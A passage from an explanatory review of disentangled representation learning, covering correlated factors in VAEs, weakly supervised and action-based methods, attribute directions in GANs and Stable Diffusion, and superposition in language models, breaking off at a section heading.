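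*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) uses foot length and body height as an example of correlated factors. Suppose the two are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.8, and we measure each in standard deviations from its average. The covariance between their sum and their difference is the variance of foot length minus the variance of height, or 1 − 1 = 0, so the sum and the difference are independent. The sum measures overall size and has a variance of 3.6. The difference measures how long the feet are for the person's height and has a variance of 0.4. A code consisting of the sum and the difference satisfies the independence penalty perfectly, yet changing either original factor changes both numbers.

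Training an ordinary VAE also favours mixing correlated factors, because its fixed distribution *p*(*z*) makes the numbers in the code independent when the decoder generates new images. If gender and blond hair had a number each, the model would generate blond men about seven times as often as they occur in CelebA. Träuble and colleagues proved a general version of this. They assume that the numbers are independent under *p*(*z*), that the true factors are dependent, and that a smooth, invertible function can turn one distribution into the other. The model can then match the distribution of the data only if its code mixes the true factors. A disentangled model therefore fits data with correlated factors worse than some entangled models do, whereas with independent factors it is one of infinitely many models that fit equally well.

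Träuble and colleagues give three reasons for keeping height and foot length as separate numbers, even if a single "size" number might be a sensible summary when tall people nearly always have long feet. The relationship may differ in another population, a user may want to change one factor alone, and a decision that should depend on one factor may otherwise depend on a protected one such as gender.

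### Adding correlations on purpose

To measure the effect, Träuble and colleagues took data sets with known, independent factors and sampled them so that two factors rose together along a line, with an adjustable amount of noise. They trained the same six VAE methods as in the 14,000-model study, with six penalty strengths and five seeds each, so every setting had 180 models. The table gives the average entanglement score for the correlated pair. A higher score means the two factors are harder to separate in the code.

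| Correlated pair | Noise 0.2 (strongest correlation) | Noise 0.4 | Noise 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| MPI3D: two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

For the other pairs of factors, the typical score stayed near 0.09 on Shapes3D, 0.13 on dSprites and 0.16 on MPI3D. The effect was therefore large on Shapes3D but small on the other two data sets, and weak correlations did little harm on any of the three. Scores that average over all factors hid the problem. Even the model with the best DCI score under the strongest Shapes3D correlation used one number for how far size and angle rose together and another for deviations from that trend, much like the sum and difference in the foot-length example.

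That model had still learned something more general than the correlation. It could reconstruct combinations that never occurred in training, such as a large object at a small viewing angle, and their codes extended the regular grid formed by the codes of the training images. Each factor had its own direction in the code, but these directions did not line up with the code's axes.

Because of this regularity, a few labels can be enough to reduce the entanglement. Träuble and colleagues used labelled images to find the two numbers in the representation that best predicted the correlated factors. They then fitted a linear regression from these numbers to the factors and replaced the numbers with the regression's predictions. With 100 labels, the entanglement score for the strongest correlation on Shapes3D fell from 0.38 to 0.17. With 10,000 it was still 0.15, about twice the score without any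 correlation. For the next strongest correlation, 100 labels lowered the score from 0.26 to 0.10, close to the score without correlation.

The linear repair failed when the factors were mixed across more than two numbers, or when a factor such as colour had no natural order. A nonlinear replacement helped in these cases. The procedure also requires someone to know which two factors are correlated and to label both.

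### A few labelled examples

Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, tested how well models can separate factors with 100 or 1,000 labelled images and many unlabelled ones. They trained more than 52,000 models on four data sets with independent factors and compared two uses of the labels.

The simpler way to use a few labels is to train many models without them, then use the labels to choose among the models. Disentanglement scores usually rely on as many as 10,000 labelled images, but MIG and DCI scores computed from only 100 ranked the models much as the full tests did, so a few labels are enough to pick out the good random seeds.

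The other use adds a term to the training objective. For each labelled image, the model pays the penalty

−Σ*ᵢ* [*vᵢ* log *s*(*rᵢ*) + (1 − *vᵢ*) log(1 − *s*(*rᵢ*))],

where *vᵢ* is the value of factor *i*, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, *rᵢ* is the *i*-th number in the mean code, and *s* is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The penalty assigns the first factor to the first number, the second factor to the second, and so on. The unlabelled images still train the encoder and decoder in the usual way. With 100 labelled images, this approach beat selection alone in 70.5 percent of comparisons. An encoder trained only on the labelled images did worse than models that also used the unlabelled ones.

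The labels did not have to be precise. Locatello and colleagues grouped factor values into at most five bins, or gave each value a 10 percent chance of being replaced with a random one, and training with 100 labels still beat selection in about two thirds of comparisons. When they labelled only two randomly chosen factors, the two approaches performed equally well. They concluded that it is better to label many factors coarsely than a few exactly.

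These results don't include a theorem showing that 100 labels are enough. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply, because it concerns methods that never observe the factors. The main version of the method also requires a complete list of factors, since someone has to record every factor for every labelled image. If only two factors are labelled, someone still has to name those two.

Correlation would make the labels less informative. A random sample of 100 CelebA training images contains 0.85 blond men on average, and about 42 percent of samples contain none. The other three groups show that gender and blond hair are different factors, so a linear rule could in principle extend to blond men. But Sagawa and colleagues trained their classifier on more than 160,000 labelled images, and it still misclassified most blond men. Choosing which images to label would therefore matter more here than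 in the balanced test sets.

### Pairs of images

Comparing two images can be easier than labelling either of them. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of photographs of different people wearing the same glasses, which are easier to collect than labels for styles of glasses. The paper also considers *rank pairs*, where someone records only which of two images has the higher value of a factor such as object size.

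Shu and colleagues state what such information guarantees by splitting disentanglement into two properties, both of which are required. A model whose first number should control size is *consistent* if the size never changes while that number stays fixed, and *restricted* if changing only that number affects no factor except size.

Suppose the training pairs share their size and nothing else, and a model generates pairs by keeping *z*₁ fixed and drawing *z*₂ twice. If the generated pairs have the same distribution as the real ones, their sizes always agree, so *z*₁ is consistent with size. But *z*₁ may not be restricted to size. If hues form a circle and are equally common, the model could determine size from *z*₁ and hue from *z*₁ + *z*₂, wrapping around the circle. Drawing *z*₂ twice then gives two unrelated hues, just as in the real pairs, but changing *z*₁ alone changes both size and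 hue.

Adding a second set of pairs that share their hue excludes this solution, because the hue must then stay the same whenever *z*₂ does. Shu and colleagues proved more generally that if every number is consistent with its own factor, the whole code is disentangled. They also proved that consistency with two overlapping groups of factors implies consistency with the overlap. Pairs that share size and hue, together with pairs that share hue and shape, therefore isolate hue.

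These definitions also work for correlated factors, because they draw the other factors from values that occur with the fixed one. The proofs assume that each image determines its factors exactly and that the model reproduces the distribution of pairs exactly. The method doesn't need the values of the factors, but someone has to know which factor each pair shares.

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) removed that requirement. Its pairs share some factors and differ in others, but no label identifies which. Such pairs help distinguish the original factors from the rotated ones in the previous section, *a* = (*h* − *g*)/√2 and *b* = (*h* + *g*)/√2, where *h* is hair lightness and *g* is lens darkness. In a pair where only the lenses differ, *h* stays the same but *a* and *b* both change, so the rotated code conflicts with the assumption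 that some factors stay the same.

Their theorem assumes continuous, independent factors, a smooth and invertible process that turns them into images, unlimited pairs of images, and a known number of changed factors. For every factor, there must also be some chance that it is the only one that stays unchanged within both of two randomly chosen pairs. Any model that matches the distribution of pairs then recovers every factor, but not their order or the scale on which each is measured.

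The practical method, Ada-GVAE, works as follows:

1. Encode both images, which gives each number in the code two clouds of possible values, one per image.
2. Measure how far apart the two clouds are for each number, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
3. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest of these distances. For distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 4, the threshold is 2.05.
4. Treat the numbers below the threshold as shared and replace their two clouds with an average. In the example, only the fourth number keeps separate values for the two images.
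5. Decode both images and train with the β-VAE objective.

After averaging, the model can encode the differences between the images only in the remaining numbers. Kulkarni and colleagues similarly averaged numbers over a batch, but they knew which factor varied.

Locatello and colleagues trained 6,000 models on pairs and compared them with 9,000 unsupervised ones on five data sets. The models trained on pairs were consistently better disentangled. Even when chosen by reconstruction error alone, they remained competitive with unsupervised models chosen with full access to labels. Ada-GVAE worked best when few factors changed at once. An older method, which must be told which factor changed, did better than Ada-GVAE when that information was complete, but got worse when other factors had also changed.

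Training on pairs also helped with correlated factors. Träuble and colleagues trained Ada-GVAE on pairs that differed in one factor but still followed the correlation, so a change in a correlated factor was usually very small. On Shapes3D, the models often reached a perfect DCI score, however strong the correlation was. This was better than the repair with 100 labels achieved, but the two experiments used different amounts and kinds of information.

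In both studies the researchers made the pairs from data sets whose factors were already listed, by changing one or more known values. Locatello and colleagues expect pairs in practice to come from sources such as neighbouring video frames, for example of a robot arm that has moved one joint. Frames from a video of a face could separate expression from head angle, but not gender from hair colour, because both normally stay the same throughout. The pairs would then not meet the theorem's condition on variety for these two factors. The method doesn't need names for the factors, but it requires the factors people care about to change separately in the available pairs.

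### An extra variable recorded with each image

Another way to remove the ambiguity is to record something else about each example, such as the time of a measurement or the class of an object. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, call this extra variable *u*. Their *identifiable VAE* (iVAE) replaces the fixed distribution of codes with one that depends on it,

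*p*(*z*|*u*) = ∏*ᵢ* *p*(*zᵢ*|*u*).

The factors must be independent of one another for each value of *u*, while their distributions may differ between values.

In the example with two Gaussian factors, *h* and *g*, the images might come from two periods. In the first period both factors have a variance of 1, so the rotated factors *a* and *b* are also independent. In the second period the variance of *g* is 9. The covariance of *a* and *b* is then (1 − 9)/2 = −4, and their correlation is −0.8. The rotation can't be detected in the first period, but it makes *a* and *b* dependent in the second, so a model whose factors must be independent in both periods rules it out.

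If only the averages of *h* and *g* had changed between the periods, the covariance would have stayed at 0 in both. This is why the theorem has two parts. In general, the iVAE recovers the factors only up to a linear mixture of fixed functions of each factor. If more than the averages changes with *u*, the mixture usually disappears, and only the order of the factors and the scale of each remain undetermined.

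On synthetic data with known factors, the iVAE came close to the true joint distribution of data and factors, while a comparison model without identifiability did not. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists the idealised conditions the guarantee needs: a model flexible enough to represent any function, an encoder that can express the exact distribution of codes for each image, infinite data, and training that finds the best possible solution.

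The factors may be correlated over the whole data set as long as *u* accounts for the correlation. For example, age and sex influence both foot length and height, so recording them as *u* would remove part of the correlation. But if taller women still have longer feet than shorter women of the same age, the model's assumption that the factors are independent given *u* is false. Researchers can use an iVAE without knowing what the factors are, but they have to find a variable that makes the factors independent and also changes their distributions in enough different ways.

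### Actions applied to a system

Experimenters often know more than a time or a class, because they choose what to do to the system they are measuring. Muñoz-Gil, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues (2026), in *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations*, use the chosen action as the extra information. These actions reveal different hidden factors without changing them. For example, weighing an object reveals its mass, and measuring the force on it in an electric field reveals its charge.

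The VAIR model has two encoders. One receives the observation and produces the mean of each number in the code. The other receives only the action and sets how much noise to add to each number. The decoder then predicts the outcome of the action from the noisy code. As in any VAE, encoding a number more precisely increases the penalty, so the model learns to add a lot of noise to numbers that don't help predict the action's outcome.

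The theorem shows that if a code keeps exactly as many numbers as are needed for each action, it separates the factors required by several actions from those required by only some of them. Suppose one experiment measures an object's weight, which depends on its mass; a second measures the electric force on it, which depends on its charge; and a third measures both. The third shares only the mass with the first and only the charge with the second, so the code has to separate mass from charge. Without the second experiment, the code (mass, mass + charge) would be equally valid, and only the mass would have its own number.

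In a test with four abstract factors, one action depended on the first two and another on the last three. VAIR gave the second factor, which both actions depended on, its own number. It mixed the third and fourth, as the theorem allows.

In a simulated physics experiment, one action was a collision with a heavy test object, and the other switched on an electric field. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues had expected the model to need both mass and charge to predict the path in the field. Instead, it learned one number for each action: the mass for the collision, and the ratio of charge to mass for the field, because acceleration in an electric field depends only on that ratio. This is the simplest code for these two experiments, though a physicist who listed charge as a factor might call it partly entangled. When an uncontrolled magnetic field made both paths depend on both properties, the model mixed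 mass and charge in both numbers.

VAIR works without a list of factors, but it requires a record of each action, observations that contain information about all the factors, and actions that depend on different factors. The choice of experiments therefore determines which factors the model can separate, much as the choice of labels does in the earlier methods.

In *Disentangling Dynamical Systems*, Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues (2026) drop the record of actions and use only the paths a system follows. They assume that each physical parameter affects few parts of the system at a time. A ball's mass, for instance, matters only for the objects in a collision, at the moment of impact. If two parameters each affect a different object, and the code stores half their sum and half their difference, predicting either object requires both numbers. The training objective therefore penalises connections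 between the numbers in the code and the parts of the system. Under further technical conditions, their theorem guarantees that a parameter is separated from the others unless another parameter affects, at every moment, everything that it affects. In four simulated environments, the method recovered parameters that the comparison methods left mixed.

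## Finding attributes in a trained image generator, with labels and without

The methods described so far mostly train a new model to separate the factors. Another line of research starts with an image generator that already produces realistic faces, keeps its weights fixed, and looks for where it represents gender, age or glasses. GANs suit this search because their codes can have directions that each change one property of the generated face. The training objective only rewards images that pass as real, so it doesn't require such directions.

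Most work on faces uses two GANs, PGGAN and StyleGAN. PGGAN was trained on a high-resolution version of CelebA, and StyleGAN on FFHQ, a more varied collection of portraits. Both generate images from a code *z* of 512 numbers, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

### Labelling half a million generated faces

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, searched these codes with a method they called InterFaceGAN. It finds a direction for each attribute as follows:

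1. Train an image classifier on CelebA's labels for smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. The same network also locates the eyes, nose and mouth, which show whether the head is turned left or right.
2. Generate 500,000 faces from random codes and score each one with the classifier.
3. For each attribute, keep the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. This leaves out ambiguous cases, such as middle-aged faces when the attribute is age.
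4. Using the codes of 70 percent of these faces, fit a linear boundary between the two groups.
5. Take the vector *n* of length 1 that is perpendicular to the boundary.

The boundary is a linear probe like those in the first section, but Shen and colleagues also used it to edit images. They assumed that an image's score for an attribute is proportional to *n* · *z*, so replacing *z* with *z* + α*n* changes the score by the same amount for every face.

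They tested each boundary on the 6,000 extreme faces they had held back and on the 480,000 faces they had not selected.

| Attribute | Accuracy on extreme faces (%) | Accuracy on all other faces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 100.0 | 90.3 |
| Gender | 98.7 | 84.2 |
| Age | 97.9 | 75.3 |
| Smile | 96.9 | 78.5 |
| Eyeglasses | 95.6 | 80.1 |

These figures measure agreement with the classifier, which makes mistakes on ambiguous faces. Always answering "no glasses" might also have matched the 80.1 percent for eyeglasses, because glasses are rare in PGGAN's images.

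The edits are better evidence. Moving along each direction changed the intended attribute, and PGGAN could even draw faces in profile, although few of its training photographs showed them. But an edited face no longer looked like the same person beyond about 5 units from a given boundary, a distance that fewer than one random code in a million exceeds. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured this loss of identity with a face recognition model in *InterFaceGAN*, a longer version of the study, which Lample and colleagues had not done for Fader Networks. On a scale from 0 (same identity) to 1, editing gender in PGGAN changed identity by 0.61 and editing the smile by 0.24.

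The search can find only attributes that someone has labelled, but the labels don't have to come from CelebA. Shen and colleagues marked 4,000 flawed images by hand and fitted a boundary for image quality. Moving along the resulting direction repaired some of the flaws.

### Removing gender from the age direction

Some of the directions overlap. For two vectors of length 1, the dot product *n*₁ · *n*₂ is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are the same.

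| Pair of attributes | Overlap of directions | Correlation of scores in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Smile and gender | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Smile and pose | −0.04 | −0.01 |

The two columns are similar because the numbers in *z* are independent and have a variance of 1, which makes the correlation between *n*₁ · *z* and *n*₂ · *z* exactly *n*₁ · *n*₂. Shen and colleagues found similar correlations in the photographs used to train PGGAN, where older men were more likely to wear glasses. The generator had learned this pattern along with the attributes, so moving along the eyeglasses direction raised the classifier's score for glasses by 0.24 and its score for "male" by 0.37.

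To change age without changing gender, Shen and colleagues subtracted from the age direction its projection onto the gender direction:

*n*_new = *n*_age − (*n*_age · *n*_gender) *n*_gender.

Both directions lie in a plane, so two coordinates are enough to follow the calculation. If the gender direction is (1, 0), an overlap of 0.49 makes the age direction (0.49, 0.87). The new direction is

(0.49, 0.87) − 0.49 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.87).

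Moving along the new age direction leaves the gender coordinate unchanged. It also ages the face more slowly, because its dot product with the original age direction is 0.87² = 0.76 instead of 1, but a larger step makes up for this. In the examples Shen and colleagues show, the original direction tended to make a face look male as it aged, and the new one largely avoided this.

Adding glasses while preserving both age and gender requires subtracting the projection onto the plane that the age and gender directions span. With the overlaps in the table, this gives

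*n*_glasses − 0.44 *n*_gender − 0.16 *n*_age.

The weights are smaller than 0.52 and 0.38 because gender and age overlap, so subtracting both projections in full would remove their shared part twice. This calculation only prevents the edit from moving the code across the gender boundary. Unlike the removal methods described earlier, such as LEACE, it leaves gender in the code.

### Why the projection failed in StyleGAN's second space

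In StyleGAN, a small network turns *z* into a second list of 512 numbers, *w*, which controls every layer of the generator. The distribution of *w* doesn't have to be a bell curve, so it can fit the attributes in the training photographs more closely. The linear boundaries were more accurate for *w* than for *z*, and the directions they gave were almost perpendicular to one another.

Making a face older in the second space still added glasses, even though that space looks well disentangled by that measure. The projection could not fix this because the overlap between the age and eyeglasses directions was close to 0, which left almost nothing to subtract. The same correction worked in the first space, where the two directions did overlap.

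Shen and colleagues offered two explanations. In 2019 they wrote that StyleGAN had learned an age direction that includes glasses but is perpendicular to the direction found for glasses alone. In 2020 they added that the linear boundaries might be inaccurate because *w* has a more complicated distribution than *z*, and suggested trying nonlinear classifiers. Under either explanation, the fitted eyeglasses direction misses some of the ways a change in *w* can put glasses on a face. A cosine near 0 between two boundaries therefore doesn't guarantee that the generator can change one attribute without the other.

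Projection also protects only the attributes that someone has scored. In *Transforming the Latent Space of StyleGAN for Real Face Editing*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) moved codes far along the gender direction in the second space of StyleGAN2. The faces changed gender, but they also changed from white to Asian.

### Principal components that people name afterwards

In *GANSpace* (2020), Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues first computed directions without labels, then looked at what each one did. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks perpendicular directions by how much the data vary along them.

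PCA finds nothing useful in *z* because *z* varies equally in every direction. The same rotational symmetry makes Gaussian factors ambiguous in the impossibility theorem. The second space has no such symmetry, so Härkönen and colleagues drew a million random codes, computed *w* for each and applied PCA to the results. BigGAN, which generates many kinds of objects, has no second space, so they applied PCA to the activations of an early layer and used linear regression to find the matching directions in *z*.

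Many of the components mixed several properties. Because StyleGAN2 passes *w* to each of its 18 layers separately, a user can change *w* for only some layers, which often alters fewer unintended properties. The table shows examples for faces, with components and layers counted from 0.

| Component | Layers changed | Visible effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | Gender, fairly well separated |
| 1 | All | Head rotation mixed with gender |
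| 1 | 0–2 | Mostly head rotation |
| 4 | 5–17 | Lighting, without the changes in age and hairstyle |
| 10 | 7–8 | Hair colour |
| 11 | 0–4 | Height of the hair above the forehead |

PCA supplies only the components. People chose the layers and names by moving sliders and watching the faces change, so part of the separation in the table comes from their choices. The resulting edits tended to be slightly more entangled than those made with InterFaceGAN's labelled directions.

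The components are nearly independent. Each has an entropy of 6.9 to 8.7 bits, and no two share more than 0.3 bits of information. Component 1 still mixes head rotation with gender, which illustrates Locatello and colleagues' point that independent numbers need not match the factors people have in mind. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, confirmed that GANSpace's edits can be highly entangled. They got better separation by replacing PCA with independent component analysis, which doesn't require perpendicular directions.

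Examining the components also revealed behaviour that a search for age or gender would not have been designed to find. Pushing a face towards "male" tended to add a microphone in front of it. The direction for wrinkles had no significant effect on children, and the one for makeup had little or no effect on male faces. When Härkönen and colleagues combined "masculine" with "child", the generator did not produce a masculine-looking child. They suggest that such behaviour comes from the training photographs.

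### Large changes and recognisable changes

PCA finds directions with a lot of variation. Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, applied a similar criterion directly to the generator's weights, without generating any images. The first step of a generator such as PGGAN computes *Az* + *b*, where *z* is the code and *A* is a matrix of learned weights. Moving the code by α*n* changes the result by α*An*, whatever the starting face. Their method, SeFa, therefore finds the unit vectors *n* that maximise ‖*An*‖². These are the eigenvectors of *A*ᵀ*A* with the largest eigenvalues, and a computer can find them in less than a second.

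In PGGAN, SeFa found directions for pose, gender, hair colour, hairstyle and brightness. Shen and Zhou count finding hair colour as an advantage over InterFaceGAN because classifiers for it are hard to obtain, although CelebA has labels for four hair colours. Hairstyle is a stronger example because a single yes-or-no label can't describe the different styles.

SeFa did not find a separate direction for eyeglasses. The direction that Shen and Zhou list for glasses raised the glasses score by only 0.09, but raised the "male" score by 0.55 and the age score by 0.46. These effects were identical to those of their gender direction. Shen and Zhou explain that SeFa searches for large variations, and adding glasses is not one. The β-VAE similarly dropped factors that affect few pixels.

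Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, looked instead for directions whose effects are easy to tell apart. They trained a set of directions together with a second network, leaving the generator unchanged. At each training step, the program picks a random code, one of the directions *k* and a distance ε between −6 and 6. It then generates one image before the move and one after it. The second network sees both images and has to infer *k* and ε. Training minimises

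*L*(*k*) + 0.25 |ε − ε̂|,

where *L*(*k*) is the cross-entropy loss for identifying the direction and ε̂ is the estimated distance. Two directions with similar effects are hard to distinguish, so training pushes them apart. The distance term prevents a shortcut in which a direction turns every face into the same fixed image, which would be easy to recognise but useless.

Eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision then judged the directions. They counted a direction as interpretable if it had a consistent effect on ten different images and changed a single, easily understood property.

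| Images | Random directions | Single numbers of the code | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Anime faces | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Celebrity faces (PGGAN) | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Objects and animals (BigGAN) | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

For celebrity faces, the learned directions were no more interpretable on average than random ones. The second network still identified them correctly 90 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for random directions. A direction can therefore have a distinctive effect that people can't describe as one property.

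The most useful direction found with the method was in BigGAN, where it turned the background white and left the main object unchanged. Voynov and Babenko used this direction to mark the object's pixels automatically in generated images. They then trained another network on these images to find the main object in real photographs, and it was competitive with methods that used the same amount of labelling.

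### Labels return for scoring

None of these three searches uses attribute labels to compute its directions, but the researchers needed people or classifiers to establish what the directions did. *LatentCLR* (2021) compares another unlabelled method with GANSpace and SeFa. The new method, GANSpace and SeFa all found directions for smiling, lipstick, curly hair, and older and younger faces. The numerical comparison covered only attributes with an available classifier, so it left out curly hair.

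Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, compared *z*, *w* and the *style parameters* in StyleGAN2. The style parameters are 9,088 numbers that the generator computes from *w*. Each one adjusts a single channel, one of the grids of values inside a layer. The researchers labelled generated faces with CelebA classifiers and calculated DCI scores for all three.

| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
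|---|---|---|---|
| *z* | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| *w* | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Style parameters | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The last two spaces contain almost the same information about the attributes, so they differ mainly in how they arrange it, as with codes A and B in the first section. StyleGAN2's style parameters came closer to having one number per factor without the penalty that a β-VAE needs to encourage this.

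To find the channels that control an attribute, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman compared the average style of faces that have the attribute with the average over all generated faces. They checked the 30 channels with the most unusual values by eye. For 16 of 26 attributes, at least one channel controlled the attribute by itself. Gender, black hair and gray hair each had exactly one such channel. They found none for "young", "chubby" or "high cheekbones", which they describe as typically entangled. Tests on three attributes suggested that 10 to 30 example images are often enough for this search, compared with the 20,000 extreme faces that InterFaceGAN uses. In equal-sized edits to gender, gray hair and lipstick, their single channels changed other attributes less than the directions from InterFaceGAN and GANSpace did.

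The researchers also searched without attribute labels for channels that affect only one region of the face, using a network that outlines regions such as hair, eyes and ears. They found 1,871, including separate channels for the shape of an ear and the presence of an earring. Not all of the channels had a meaning that people could name. The researchers wrote that there is no objective way to determine which ones are meaningful, and they judged the most localised channels themselves.

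Directions found in a generator can also be used to learn a disentangled representation. *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models* (2021) first finds perpendicular directions in an ordinary GAN, then generates images and trains an encoder to recover each image's position along those directions. Each image is generated from a known position, so nobody has to label it. The encoder can then process real photographs.

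### Blond hair in Stable Diffusion 3.5

More recent image generators take a written prompt. Stable Diffusion 3.5 is a *diffusion model*, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. A separate text network first converts the prompt into an *embedding*, here a list of about 1.3 million numbers. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders as unconstrained feature models for semantic composition*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) looked for attributes in these embeddings without changing either network.

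The researchers started from a list of concepts that included blond hair, dark hair, blue eyes, standing, holding a gun, and being on a boat. They generated about 1,500 prompts that combined these concepts in different ways. The labels are records of which concepts each prompt contains, so nobody had to annotate the images.

Each concept has a block of ten numbers, which are zero for every prompt that lacks the concept and take the same learned values for every prompt that has it. A linear decoder learns to reconstruct the embeddings from these blocks. Since both the decoder and a concept's ten values are the same for all prompts, each concept always adds the same vector *v* to the reconstruction:

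embedding ≈ *v*_dark hair + *v*_blue eyes + *v*_boat + …

To change the hair from dark to blond, the method subtracts *v*_dark hair and adds *v*_blond hair. It is therefore close to a regression on labelled concepts, and its edits move along a direction, as in InterFaceGAN. El Harzli and colleagues suggest that larger blocks might separate the concepts more finely. But in this version of the method, a single number per concept would already let the decoder add any vector, so larger blocks can't improve the fit.

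To test new combinations, the researchers left some out of the training prompts. No training prompt described a person with both blond hair and blue eyes in certain settings, such as on horseback or on a boat. The researchers took prompts for dark-haired, blue-eyed people in these settings, swapped the hair colour in the reconstructed embedding and generated the images. They inspected more than 50 images and judged that the hair colour had changed correctly in all of them.

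El Harzli and colleagues acknowledge that hair colour may be an easy case and that their edits sometimes altered other parts of the image. They did not measure these side effects or compare their method with other editing methods. Because they controlled the prompts, they could choose which attributes appeared together, which avoided a problem with CelebA, where blond men are rare.

El Harzli and colleagues studied a generator that was already trained, but they introduced labels before the search began, as InterFaceGAN does. Most sparse autoencoders learn their own list of directions, which people interpret afterwards. El Harzli and colleagues instead fixed the list and the names in advance, so their method can't discover a concept that is missing from the list.

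## More features than dimensions: sparse autoencoders on language models

Unlike El Harzli and colleagues, researchers who study a trained language model usually have no list of concepts to start from. They begin with its *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally. For each *token* (a word or part of a word), every layer produces a list of hundreds or thousands of these numbers. A *feature* is a property that the model represents in its activations, and researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction.

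Reading the numbers one at a time often doesn't reveal the features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit, or *neuron*, in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to unrelated things is called *polysemantic*. Code B in the first section also mixed its factors, and rotating it was enough to separate them, but no rotation can give every feature its own number if there are more features than numbers.

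### Three features in two numbers

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions. They call this *superposition*. Suppose a network has to store three features in two numbers. It can use three directions at 120 degrees to one another:

*w*₁ = (1, 0), *w*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), *w*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

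The network stores features by adding up the directions of those present. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the stored numbers with that feature's direction and replaces any negative result with zero, an operation called a ReLU.

| Features present | Stored numbers | Dot products | After cutting negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
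| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature comes back perfectly, because its interference with the other two is negative and the ReLU removes it. If two features are active together, each comes back at half strength, and if all three are active, they cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well only if features rarely occur together.

To see how rare they have to be, suppose that each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the others. The squared error is 0 with one feature present, 0.5 with two and 3 with all three, so the average error is 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. The network could instead give two features an axis each and always output *p* for the third, for an average error of *p*(1 − *p*).

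| Probability of each feature | Error with three overlapping directions | Error with two axes and a guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.090 |
| 0.01 | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |

The two errors are equal at *p* = 1/3. Below that, overlapping directions are better, and at *p* = 0.01 their error is about 65 times smaller.

Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in networks that learned their own directions. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and recover them. When all the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as a pentagon. A network without the ReLU never benefits from superposition and behaves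 like principal component analysis.

Correlation between features also affected the arrangement. If a network had room for only one of two features *a* and *b* that tended to occur together, it stored their combination (*a* + *b*)/√2 and discarded their difference. A VAE can similarly learn a single "size" number from height and foot length.

Larger networks have far more room for overlapping directions. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Many features of text are also very rare. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models store information about individual people, including some of the researchers themselves, whose names probably make up less than one in a million tokens. Superposition does occur in their toy networks, but the evidence for it in large language models is less direct.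 Part of that evidence is that superposition would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic.

### A possible reason why disentangling is hard

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) notes that disentanglement research usually assumes no more factors than dimensions. The β-VAE, for example, had ten dimensions for the five factors of dSprites. Elhage and colleagues agree that a few important variables, such as an object's orientation, explain a lot of the data. But they suggest that many rare features, individually unimportant, may together matter a great deal. The microphone that Härkönen and colleagues noticed in front of some generated faces could be one such feature.

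Elhage and colleagues saw no reason image generators wouldn't use superposition too, and conjectured that it may be a major reason disentanglement is difficult. They added that the usual training methods may encourage it. A rare feature, which is zero most of the time, doesn't fit the bell curve that VAEs and GANs typically assume for each number in the code, but the sum of many rare features comes closer to one. Combining many rare features in each number would therefore fit the assumption better than giving each feature its own number.

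Elhage and colleagues did not test this conjecture on a VAE or a GAN. Superposition can't be the main explanation for the failures on dSprites, because the code had more numbers than there were factors. The ambiguity that Locatello and colleagues proved is enough to explain those failures. The conjecture is more plausible for photographs and text, which have many more properties than any list of factors used in the experiments.

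### Why anyone would want a complete list

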